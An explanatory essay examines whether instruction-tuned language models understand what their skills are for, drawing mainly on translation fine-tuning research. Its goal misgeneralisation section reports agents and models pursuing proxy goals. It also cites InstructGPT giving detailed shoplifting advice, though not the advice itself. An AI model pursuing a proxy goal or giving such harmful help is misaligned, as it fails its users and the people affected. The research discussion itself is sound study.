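# Do instruction-tuned language models understand what their skills are for?

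## What would it mean for a model to understand what a skill is for?

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and estimate what text comes next. Developers make them in stages, which *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) explains for lawyers. In pre-training, the network processes a vast body of unlabelled text, such as books and web pages, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It takes less computing power and far less data than pre-training, but more human work, because people have to prepare the examples.

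A base model can do a good deal that it does not do when asked. A German sentence with "Translate this into English" above it might come from a language textbook, and in a textbook the next line may well be another exercise. Base models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 could handle new tasks after a few worked examples in the prompt, but, as Kumar (2026), in *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, points out, they could not follow arbitrary instructions. Instruction tuning closes that gap. It is fine-tuning on instructions paired with the desired responses, across many kinds of task, translation among them. An invented but typical record might look like this:

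| Instruction | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the sentence into English. | Der Zug nach Ulm fährt heute nicht. | The train to Ulm is not running today. |

Training gives the model the instruction and the input, and adjusts its parameters to make the response more probable. After training on enough varied records, the model can often follow instructions for tasks that were not in the training set.

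Each record is a demonstration, an example of the desired behaviour that does not include the reason anyone wants it. The record above contains a German sentence and an English one, but nothing about the traveller on the platform who cannot read the departure board and needs to know whether to find another way to Ulm. Translating is a skill, something a model can do on request. Its purpose is the end it serves for the people who want it, which here is to let someone act on a text they could not read.

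Performing a skill, recognising a request for it and understanding its purpose are different achievements. In translation, a model performs the skill when it turns German text into correct English. It recognises the request when it works out from the prompt that someone wants a translation (researchers call this task recognition). It understands the purpose when what it does depends, in the right way, on what the translation is for. Instruction tuning trains performance and recognition directly, since a response in the wrong language or to a different task counts as an error. It doesn't directly train an understanding of purpose, although a model may already have learned a good deal about purpose from pre-training text in which people discuss translations and complain about bad ones.

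People, too, can follow a demonstration closely without seeing its point. Kumar describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten (2005) in which children watched an adult complete a simple task and then copied even the arbitrary actions, whereas chimpanzees skipped the irrelevant steps and went straight for the goal. Kumar takes this as evidence that humans evolved a bias towards following instructions. How closely the children and chimpanzees copied the demonstration was clearly a poor measure of who was attending to the goal, and nobody would conclude from it that the children understood less in general.

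### Four tests

A model that understands what a skill is for should behave differently from one that doesn't, and the notice about the train shows how.

Suppose the prompt adds that the English is for a student who wants to see German word order. A useful translation would then be "The train to Ulm runs today not", which would be clumsy for a traveller. For a display with room for four words, "Ulm train not running" would do. A model that returns the same sentence for the traveller, the student and the display fails a test of *adaptation*.

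Sometimes a translation helps nobody. The notice may already be in English, or the user may have understood the German and be asking, in German, for another way to get to Ulm. A model passes the test of *restraint* if it leaves the text alone or asks what the user wants, instead of translating anyway.

*Extension* concerns cases unlike those in the training set. Suppose every training sentence was plain prose and the new notice reads "SEV ab Bahnhofsvorplatz". SEV is the German railways' abbreviation for a rail replacement service. Keeping an abbreviation unchanged is often reasonable in translation, but here the reader would not know what it meant, so a translation that serves its purpose would say something like "replacement buses from the station forecourt". Of the tests, this one has the clearest basis in philosophy. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding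 in Large Language Models*, start from a tradition that treats understanding as a grasp of how things connect. On that account, understanding, unlike a store of separate facts, lets an agent cope with new circumstances and work out what would happen if things were different.

The remaining test is whether the reasons a model gives for its output actually shaped it. Suppose a model explains that it kept a translated sentence short because the display is narrow. The sentence should then be longer when the task doesn't involve a narrow display. If it is the same, the explanation was plausible as a remark about translation but had little to do with what produced the output.

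Failing one of these tests is evidence that a model doesn't understand what a skill is for only if the model has the ability the test requires. A model that doesn't know what SEV stands for may still understand why people read notices, so the tester should also ask it what the abbreviation means. A pass can also mislead, because developers may have trained the model on that very case. A model that has seen a thousand demonstrations of leaving English text in English may have learned to do so without understanding why.

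Restraint is particularly easy to misjudge. Mik cites a letter that GPT-4 wrote, on request, in support of an electron's candidacy for US president, and argues that a model with any understanding of the world would have refused. But a person who asks for such a letter presumably wants to be amused, and the letter serves that purpose. Mik also held that language models were technically incapable of questioning a user's instructions. That view concerned the models of early 2024, but it can be tested because it is about behaviour.

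### Many aims fit the same examples

High scores on ordinary translation cannot show what a model is aiming at, because different aims can lead to the same response on every example. "Put any German text into English" and "help the reader act on the text" both lead to the response in the record above, and they would agree on nearly any other ordinary record. Even ten thousand more records of the same sort would not distinguish the two aims, and one translation experiment used only 32.

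*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this point with simple video games. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives numerical rewards. In a game called CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

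The name for this is goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation and pursues the wrong goal with them. The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues give compares two explanations of the agent's path through a level, τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and averages over the candidates, weighting each by its prior probability:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · P(R), summed over all candidates R

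The other explanation, D(τ), treats the agent as a device that optimises nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new environment but its behaviour still looks purposeful, meaning that A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average. Each candidate goal then has a probability proportional to P(τ | R) · P(R). So even a record of the agent's whole path gives only a probability distribution over goals. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of each level, and it took further experiments to favour "move right".

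Another of their games is more relevant to the question of purpose. The agent collects keys and uses them up to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the spare keys were useless. The agents were pursuing keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests. A model that translates whenever it is given foreign text, regardless of what the user needs, would make the same mistake.

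More varied training helps a model learn the intended aim. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much better at going for the coin. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to do so without any such levels in its rewarded training, by continuing to learn in the altered levels with no information about reward. But examples can distinguish two aims only if they include a case where the aims disagree, and it is hard to think of such cases for every aim in advance. Some developers have also tried to narrow down the possible aims by giving the reason along with the demonstration.

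*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Two versions of a network can both do well on the training data but behave differently on new data, and which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases and on chance. A model meets the paper's definition if its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal even though it could carry out the intended task there, perhaps after slight tuning. The model need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

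In one of their cases, they gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", even though the prompt had told it to provide the value once all the variables were known. The purpose of asking is to learn unknown values, but the examples were equally consistent with a rule of always asking at least once. Gopher is an old model and was prompted, not fine-tuned, for this task, so the case shows how such an error can arise but not how often current models make it.

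Shah and colleagues also discuss InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When both models were asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced a list of similar questions, as a base model might, while InstructGPT gave detailed advice. They suggest this happened because fine-tuning had mostly involved innocuous questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer if it does no harm" lead to the same response.

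This is a much weaker case than the games, and the paper calls it only a "possible example". During training, OpenAI told the people who rated responses to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the fault lay in what the training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective fails to capture what the designers want. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes the example as speculative. The same difficulty will arise with any deployed model, because one has to know what the training rewarded before blaming the model for missing its purpose, and outsiders usually don't know that.

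### The dispute over the word "understanding"

Some philosophers and linguists would object that no behaviour, however apt, amounts to understanding. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) makes the best-known argument on that side. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use expressions to get across or get done, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. A system trained on text alone sees only the expressions, so it has no way to learn the relation. Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander needs a weapon against a bear, it has no idea what she is asking for.

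Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained entirely on text prediction. They exempt datasets that specify how one piece of text relates to another, and they leave open how to judge a model that summarises when given a cue such as "tl;dr". The model may only have learned to find instances of a relation, or the cue may have given it something beyond form. Instruction tuning, which uses pairs of requests and responses, seems to raise the same open question. Bender and Koller also accept that if models trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as models trained on matched pairs, then accurate translation would not require understanding.

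*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) criticizes later papers for citing this argument as if it were a finding about how particular models perform. The argument is about what is possible in principle.

Functionalists reply that a state gets its meaning from the role it plays. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that meaning arises from how internal states relate to one another, so we have to look inside a model and cannot conclude from its training data or objective alone that it lacks meaning. Beckmann and Queloz collect studies that look inside models, including one that found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet corresponding to the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern appeared in response to pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and when researchers amplified it, the model wrote that it was the bridge.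 These findings are better evidence that the model has a working concept of the bridge than fluent text about bridges would be.

Functionalism does not make behaviour sufficient for understanding either. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass any fixed list of tests, which is a reason to keep changing the test cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports O'Connor's similar conclusion that behaviour alone cannot settle whether models take part in "language games", Wittgenstein's term for the shared activities in which words have their use.

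Research on language processing has still mostly relied on behavioural evidence, as *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have and, according to the paper, language models lack. Adaptation, restraint, extension and matching reasons are tests of functional understanding. A model could pass all four without persuading Bender and Koller that it understands meaning. A failure is harder to dismiss, because "SEV from Bahnhofsvorplatz" doesn't help the traveller reach Ulm, whichever theory of meaning is right.

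## What does a model learn when it is fine-tuned to translate?

Before fine-tuning, Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, sometimes starts an acceptable translation when given only a request, but then often keeps writing. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports this behavior and examines how few examples are needed to make the model a usable translator. The results also show what else a model may learn from those examples.

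### How many examples it takes

Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with the base version of Llama 2 that has 7 billion parameters. Each training example consisted of a source sentence S, placed inside an instruction, and a reference translation made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on (a token is a word or part of one). Training adjusted the parameters to reduce this quantity, the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁, I(S)), summed over the tokens of the translation

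Here I(S) is the source sentence together with its instruction. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the reference a higher probability. So a model that favoured "No train to Ulm today" would have a higher loss if the reference was "The train to Ulm is not running today", even though either sentence would tell a traveller what they need to know.

For each example, the researchers picked an instruction at random from a pool of 31. Many were plain requests such as "Translate the given text from German to English", and others asked what the text would mean in the target language. None mentioned a reader or a use for the translation.

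The training data covered ten directions, between English and each of Czech, German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. The test sentences covered the same ten plus English to Croatian, which was not in the training data. Zhu and colleagues scored the output with two automatic measures, BLEU and COMET. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. COMET is a neural network that estimates quality, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and its scores match human judgments more closely than BLEU's do.

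| Training examples | Result, averaged over the 11 test directions |
|---|---|
| 16 | Much better than putting one or three examples in the prompt |
| 32 | As good as or better than three instruction-tuned models |
| 1,024 | About 2 COMET points above 32 examples |
| 74,623 | About 0.5 COMET points above 1,024 examples |

The three instruction-tuned models were general-purpose assistants of about the same size, including Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Mistral 7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved similarly with more data. Translation from English into Chinese and Japanese was an exception to the average, because fine-tuning on 32 examples gave a lower COMET score there than putting a single example in the prompt. The researchers also used around a thousand more translated sentences in most directions to decide which version of the model to keep, so 32 slightly understates how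 much translated text went into the result.

A set of 32 sentences contains only three or four for each direction, which is too few to teach a model Czech. The examples must have drawn on something the model already had. Tests with Icelandic and Hausa, which barely feature in Llama 2's pre-training text, support this. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples in either language, the model produced text in that language, but the translations often differed greatly in meaning from the source. These results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches format and style while abilities come from the base model's training.

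Later work on newer models suggests the same. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the length of the shortest program they could find that would make a model perform a task well. They tested translation, mathematics and instruction following on SmolLM3 and OLMo 3. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, which resembles the slow gains that Zhu and colleagues got from larger training sets. *TopXGen* (2025) similarly hypothesises that early training steps help Google's Gemma 3 27B infer the structure of the translation task rather than teach it to translate.

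If the ability comes from pre-training, it should depend more on how well a model knows each language than on which pairs of languages it has seen together. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Interlingua Hypothesis* with Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. They gave each language one score as a source and one as a target, and the sum of the two accounted for 93% of the variation in BLEU scores across language pairs for Llama and 88% for Aya. This leaves little variation that could come from mechanisms specific to one pair, such as German to Czech. Further training on text in a single language also produced much of the improvement that came from training on matched translations. However, Brinton and colleagues make no claim about how the ability arose, and it may have required some translations in the pre-training text.

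### Where the network recognises the task

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each token's representation draw on earlier tokens, so information from an instruction can reach the representation of the sentence to be translated. Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for the point at which a model has recognised translation as its task. They gave models an instruction, some example translations or both, followed by a new sentence, and blocked attention to the instruction or examples from a chosen layer onwards. If the model still translated correctly, the information that it should write in French, for example, must have reached the new sentence's representation before that layer.

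The models barely translated at all when attention to the context was blocked from an early layer onward. Starting the block later, in the middle layers, raised performance steeply, with jumps of more than 20 BLEU points, and delaying it further made little difference. In Llama 7B, which has 32 layers, the plateau began around layer 14 for French to English and around layer 18 for English to French. Performance was much worse when attention to the source sentence was blocked as well, so the model still relied on the sentence after it no longer needed to attend to the request.

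The chat version of Llama reached its plateau at the same layers as the base version. Instruction tuning had made the model better at using an instruction when the examples were masked, but apparently hadn't changed where it recognised the task. In a separate experiment on two smaller models, GPT-Neo and BLOOM, Sia and colleagues fine-tuned one layer at a time on 800 sentence pairs. Tuning layers near the start of the region where the model recognised the task often produced the greatest gains, and tuning the late layers helped much less.

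Consistent with this, Stap and Monz (2025), in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning and found that the middle layers changed most, especially layer 12. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning less than 5% of Llama 2 7B's parameters, chosen for their importance to translation, produced better translations than fine-tuning all of them and did less damage to other abilities. Much of the change from fine-tuning therefore seems to occur in the part of the network that determines what the task is.

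The prompts in these experiments, though, contained no information beyond "Write this sentence in French," so the results cannot show whether a model represents any reason for wanting French. Sia and colleagues also tested only small models, on French and, more briefly, Portuguese.

### "Translate as asked" or "write English"

If 32 examples are enough for the model to recognise the task, the choice of examples matters a lot. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,024 examples of a single translation direction. They trained six such models, covering both directions between German and English, Chinese and English, and German and French. The models trained on German to English or Chinese to English could translate into English from all the test languages, with at least 98.6% of the COMET score of a model trained on all ten directions. But they did badly when translating from English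 into other languages, and often repeated the source sentence.

It isn't obvious at first why a model that has learned to translate would hand back the text unchanged. Suppose every training example looks like the record about the train to Ulm. At least two rules fit all the examples:

| Rule | German source, English requested | Czech source, English requested | English source, German requested |
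|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into the language requested | English translation | English translation | German translation |
| Write the content in English | English translation | English translation | The same English sentence |

The rules give the same output in the first two columns, which is why the model passed every test of translation into English. They give different outputs when the source is "The train to Ulm is not running today" and the request is for German. The wrong rule is to put the source's content into English, and the best way to do that with an English sentence is to copy it. The model's echo was therefore correct under that rule, although it looked like a breakdown.

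The test instruction named the target language, so the model had the information it needed. But that language had been English in all 1,024 training examples, so ignoring the name had never increased the loss. The model was also capable of writing German, since the same base model did so after 32 examples in mixed directions. This makes the failure a good case of goal misgeneralisation. The model failed to recognise the request, which is more basic than failing to see its purpose, though the result was also useless to anyone who needed the German.

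Ambiguous examples are only part of the explanation. The wrong rule "write French" fits German-to-French data just as well as the wrong rule "write English" fits German-to-English data, yet training on German to French left the model able to translate English into Chinese with almost no loss. In Langosco and colleagues' formula, the difference must therefore lie in the prior, P(R), which is how strongly the model favoured each rule before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 treats English differently because its pre-training data was mostly English. That seems plausible, but they didn't test a base model pre-trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

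Fine-tuning generalized across translation directions better than examples in the prompt did. The base model scored 75.0 on COMET for German to English when the prompt contained three German-to-English examples, but 44.4 when it contained three English-to-German examples. Some outputs under such mismatched prompts contained Chinese characters, emojis or times of day. A model fine-tuned on English to German could still translate German into English, with some loss of quality. Fine-tuning had taught the model something more general than continuing the pattern in the prompt, though it sometimes generalized in the wrong way.

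### Losing directions that were not in the training set

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the single-direction experiment on newer models. The closest later experiments train on translations in both directions, so a model can't succeed by always writing English. But most of their training examples, like most translated text, still have English on one side.

Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on 117,000 sentence pairs between English and five other languages. They then tested it on pairs that combined two of those five, such as German to Czech. The model had seen German sources and Czech translations during fine-tuning, but every German source had been translated into English. The rule "if the source is German, write English" therefore fitted the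 data, and only a request to translate German into another language, such as Czech, could show whether the model had learned it.

| Llama 3 8B on pairs such as German to Czech | Output in the right language | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.1% | 63.8 |
| After fine-tuning with instructions in English | 22.1% | 57.2 |
| After fine-tuning with instructions in the target language | 82.0% | 70.9 |

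Meanwhile, the score on the directions in the training set rose from 76.9 to 81.4, so a developer who tested only those would have seen only improvement. Researchers call such a loss catastrophic forgetting. "Forgetting" is slightly misleading here, because output in the wrong language doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to translate into Czech. In the third row of the table, the researchers used the same sentences but wrote each instruction in the language of the desired translation, which gave the model a stronger cue to that language. This prevented most of the damage. Since this was a separate round of training, it doesn't prove that the damaged model could still have translated into Czech, but it does show that training on those sentences need not destroy the ability.

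Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B lost little after training on the same data, so the failure isn't universal. Liu and Niehues found that forgetting depends on the amount of fine-tuning data relative to the size of the model. When they trained on 12,000 sentences per language pair, from a collection covering Javanese, Malay and Tagalog, performance hardly changed on translation directions outside the training set. At 120,000 it began to fall, and at 1.2 million the losses were severe. Larger models lost less than smaller ones. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, gave no clear protection against forgetting.

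How the request specifies the language also matters. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with a code for each language in place of the instructions. On languages that had not been targets in fine-tuning, the model trained with instructions averaged 65.3 on COMET and the one trained with codes averaged 60.9. A model that can use the words "to Indonesian" has some basis for handling that request even if it never appeared in fine-tuning, but it has very little basis for interpreting a code it has never seen.

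The more direct remedy is to add examples in which the rules conflict. Stap and Monz did this with TowerBase 7B, a model built on Llama 2 and trained further on multilingual text. They tested it on translation between six languages, including Czech, Japanese and Ukrainian, that were not in the Tower model's original fine-tuning data. Without fine-tuning for the task, it wrote in the wrong language 65% of the time. Fine-tuning on 30 directions among six other languages cut this to 31%. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions among the twelve languages eliminated output in the wrong language.

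Zhu and colleagues found that 1,024 examples between English and German worked as well as examples in every direction. This may not conflict with Stap and Monz's result, because all eleven of Zhu and colleagues' main test directions have English on one side. Stap and Monz also scored differently, giving no credit for translations in the wrong language, which ordinary COMET can score too generously. The drop Zhu and colleagues measured may therefore understate how badly the models trained to write English failed.

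### Picking up literal translation

Fine-tuning can also teach a model the right target language but a bad idea of what a translation is. To see how flawed examples affect a model, Zhu and colleagues replaced some sentences in their training data with machine translations. In the harsher version, they ran each word through a translation system separately and joined the results. An English sentence about the train to Ulm might become "Der Zug zu Ulm ist nicht laufen heute", which keeps the English word order and uses the wrong word for a train running.

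After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples of English with word-by-word German translations, the model translated literally into English as well as German. It turned the German sentence "Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich" into "The find I honestly said very annoying". When fine-tuned on clean English-to-German examples instead, it wrote "I find that really annoying". It also translated Chinese sentences into similarly broken English. None of the training examples had English as the target, so the model cannot have copied these phrases from them. It had apparently learned that translating means replacing one word after another, and applied this to languages and directions that the examples didn't cover.

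Word-by-word Hausa did much less harm, particularly to translation out of English. Zhu and colleagues explain this by how well the model knew each language. They argue that Llama 2 knew enough German to imitate the pattern in the flawed sentences. On their account, it knew so little Hausa that it could hardly tell flawed sentences from good ones, so it learned only that the task was to translate.

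Alternatively, the model may have learned literal translation from the Hausa examples too, but as a habit of writing Hausa rather than a general rule about translation. Zhu and colleagues left the Hausa directions out of this test because the model's Hausa was so poor, so their test would have missed a habit confined to Hausa. One could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the model wrote more literal Hausa after the flawed examples than after clean ones, ideally using a base model with decent Hausa. Nobody seems to have repeated the noise experiment on a newer model.

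Flaws in the source sentences, as opposed to the translations, did little damage. The loss covers only the tokens of the translation, so training doesn't directly push the model to reproduce errors in the source. Some models trained to write English were better at translating out of English when their training sources were flawed than when they were clean. It is unclear why, and the simple "write English" explanation doesn't predict it.

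Training on good translations can also make a model translate worse if the same sentences are repeated too often. In *NiuTrans.LMT*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 4B on translations between dozens of languages and English or Chinese. Much of the data consisted of the same sentences in every language, so one Chinese sentence could be the correct translation of dozens of source sentences. Translation out of English and Chinese improved, but for widely used languages into Chinese the COMET score fell from 85.4 to 73.6. The model wrote fluent sentences that did not match the source. Luo and colleagues think it had learned to produce familiar target sentences without relying much on the source. When they kept only about 5% of the repeated examples into English and Chinese, the score rose to 86.6. The problem also appeared in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Stap and Monz saw no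 such collapse with similar data, perhaps because they used only twelve languages; in Luo and colleagues' tests, the damage grew with the number of languages.

The errors in the word-by-word experiment were deliberate and extreme, but ordinary training data contains milder ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, had expert translators mark overly literal passages in 500 examples sampled from a widely used translation training set. The translators marked more than a fifth of the text in 34% of the German-to-English examples and 40% of the English-to-Chinese ones. Li and colleagues then had language models polish the reference translations, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the results. Both models wrote more natural translations, according to human judges and automatic measures, so the literal examples had caused at least some of the unnatural phrasing.

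Li and colleagues also found a sign that models can write more naturally than they do when translating. Telling GPT-4 to make its translation natural did not reliably help, and in one comparison the share of noticeably literal documents rose from 50% to 53%. When GPT-4 translated the text first and then polished the result, under the same stylistic requirements, the share fell from 43% to 25%. They conclude that the word "translate" prompts models to work literally, a habit learned from training on translations. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so for GPT-4 the link to training is a guess. Polishing also gives the model a second attempt at the text, which might have helped regardless of what it had learned about translation.

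## Do models use the meaning of an instruction or only recognise the kind of task?

A model may translate a German sentence into English just because the prompt is laid out like a language exercise, with a gap after the sentence. In that case, the model has recognised the kind of task but made little use of the words "Translate the sentence into English". Researchers can test for this by changing what the instruction asks for and leaving the rest of the prompt the same. A model that uses the instruction's meaning should then do something different.

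### Misleading instructions

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tried this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one piece of text follows from another. From "The train to Ulm is not running today" it follows that nobody can take that train today, but not that it will run tomorrow. Webson and Pavlick wrote more than 30 templates for putting such pairs to a model:

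| Kind of template | What accompanies the two texts |
|---|---|
| Proper | "Are we justified in saying that" the second text is true? |
| Misleading | A question about something else, such as whether the text is grammatical |
| Irrelevant | A remark about overcooked fish flakes |
| Empty | Nothing |

Someone who follows an instruction about grammar should do badly on an inference task, because they will be answering a different question. Most of the models did not consistently do worse with such instructions. Given between 4 and 256 examples to learn from, they learned as quickly with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did about equally well with proper, misleading and irrelevant text when its prompt contained 16 examples. The models did far worse with empty templates, so the extra text did have some effect.

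Instruction tuning had mixed effects. With no examples to learn from, T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. Yet it scored 78% when asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with one of the proper instructions. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. When there were examples to learn from, the instruction-tuned T0 was less sensitive to the instruction than T5, the model it was built on. T0 was trained on hundreds of prompts, which helps a model cope with different wordings of the same task but may also have made T0 less sensitive to instructions for a different task.

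The choice of answer words mattered much more. After 32 examples, a small model called ALBERT was 22.2 percentage points more accurate when "yes" meant that the second text followed from the first than when "no" did. T0 learned faster from a misleading question with yes-or-no answers than from a proper question whose answers were "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with pathological instructions. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption by giving similar prompts to online workers and four instruction-tuned models. One irrelevant prompt was a complaint about English inflections. T0++ had scored 72% with it in the earlier study, and Webson and Pavlick had found it difficult to imagine a person matching that. The workers scored 79%, though on examples chosen to be easy. With no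 usable instruction, they apparently guessed that the experimenter wanted to know whether one text followed from the other. Making the same guess does not show that a model lacks understanding.

People and most of the models did respond differently to the misleading prompts. The researchers used only sentence pairs for which the task in the prompt and inference had opposite answers, so each response showed which task the respondent had done. People generally did what the prompt asked, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep doing inference. GPT-4 responded more like people, but not consistently. When the prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the inference answer every time.

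### Learning the form of the answer

Those experiments changed the prompts given to models that were already trained, whereas Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions used in training. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt normally contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples, and they altered the definitions and the examples in separate experiments.

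In one experiment, they reduced each definition to its output space, the set of permitted answers. A definition such as "Decide whether the customer liked the restaurant; answer positive or negative" would become "positive, negative". For tasks that required free text, they removed the definition completely. In the other experiment, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked examples with ones that had the right format but the wrong answer, such as a delighted review labelled "negative".

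Models trained and tested with the stripped definitions scored almost the same as models given the full ones. False examples in training made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training items per task, and only a slight difference with 200.

Kung and Peng then compared the tuned model with a baseline that knew the permitted answers and picked one at random:

| Classification tasks outside the training set | Exactly correct answers |
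|---|---|
| T5 before instruction tuning | 12.78% |
| Random choice among the permitted answers | 42.6% |
| T5 tuned on one item per task | 43% |
| T5 tuned on 200 items per task | 52% |

Tuning on a single item per task raised the share of answers in the correct format from 27% to 97%. A model could therefore gain 30 points just by learning to choose from the list. The further rise to 52% must have another cause, which the comparison doesn't identify.

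The manipulations also left the models with some information about the task. A model without a definition still had two worked examples in its prompt, from which it could often infer the task, and a model with false examples still had the definition. When Kung and Peng put false examples into the test prompts, performance fell for every version of the model, so the tuned models were using the content of the examples. The earlier *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (2022) had also concluded that on some tasks instruction-tuned models learn the pattern of the correct examples rather than the content of the instruction.

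Kung and Peng found a different result with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. When they removed the definitions without training the model further, its score on free-text tasks, which measures overlap with reference answers, fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Its classification accuracy fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%. Alpaca evidently relied on information in the definitions, particularly when it had no list of answers to choose from.

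### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If one training item per task can teach a model the format, instruction tuning may teach mostly format. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the general version of this idea, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training. Alignment, the training that turns the model into an assistant, then teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

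To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. Human judges compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. In 43% of the comparisons with GPT-4, they preferred LIMA's response or saw no significant difference. The researchers also examined 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements. These results support the hypothesis, as do the 32-example translation model and the models in the next section that follow instructions without any instruction data.

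LIMA's training set included 13 examples that declined harmful requests and explained why. These few examples taught the model to decline, and it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It was more likely to give an unsafe response when the malicious intent was only implied and it had to work out what the user wanted.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, studied which words fine-tuning changes. They had a tuned model write a response, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of it when given the same instruction and the response up to that point. When the tuned model was trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters, the two models usually agreed. Most of the difference was in the first 5% of each sentence, where the tuned model had learned how to begin. Training sets 52 or 326 times larger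 brought no significant improvement.

Tuning all the parameters changed the responses throughout, often for the worse. Models tuned this way repeated details from training examples on similar subjects in answers where those details were false. A model tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples was more factual and useful than one fully tuned on 326,000.

These findings fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that the changes are trivial. The base model was continuing a response that the tuned model had already begun. Once "The train to Ulm" is written, a base model can easily finish the English sentence. Those opening words had already made the response a translation instead of another exercise, so changing a few tokens can change the whole task. Ghosh and colleagues also used open datasets and single exchanges, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 beat all their fine-tuned models. They attribute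 this to better data or to training on human feedback.

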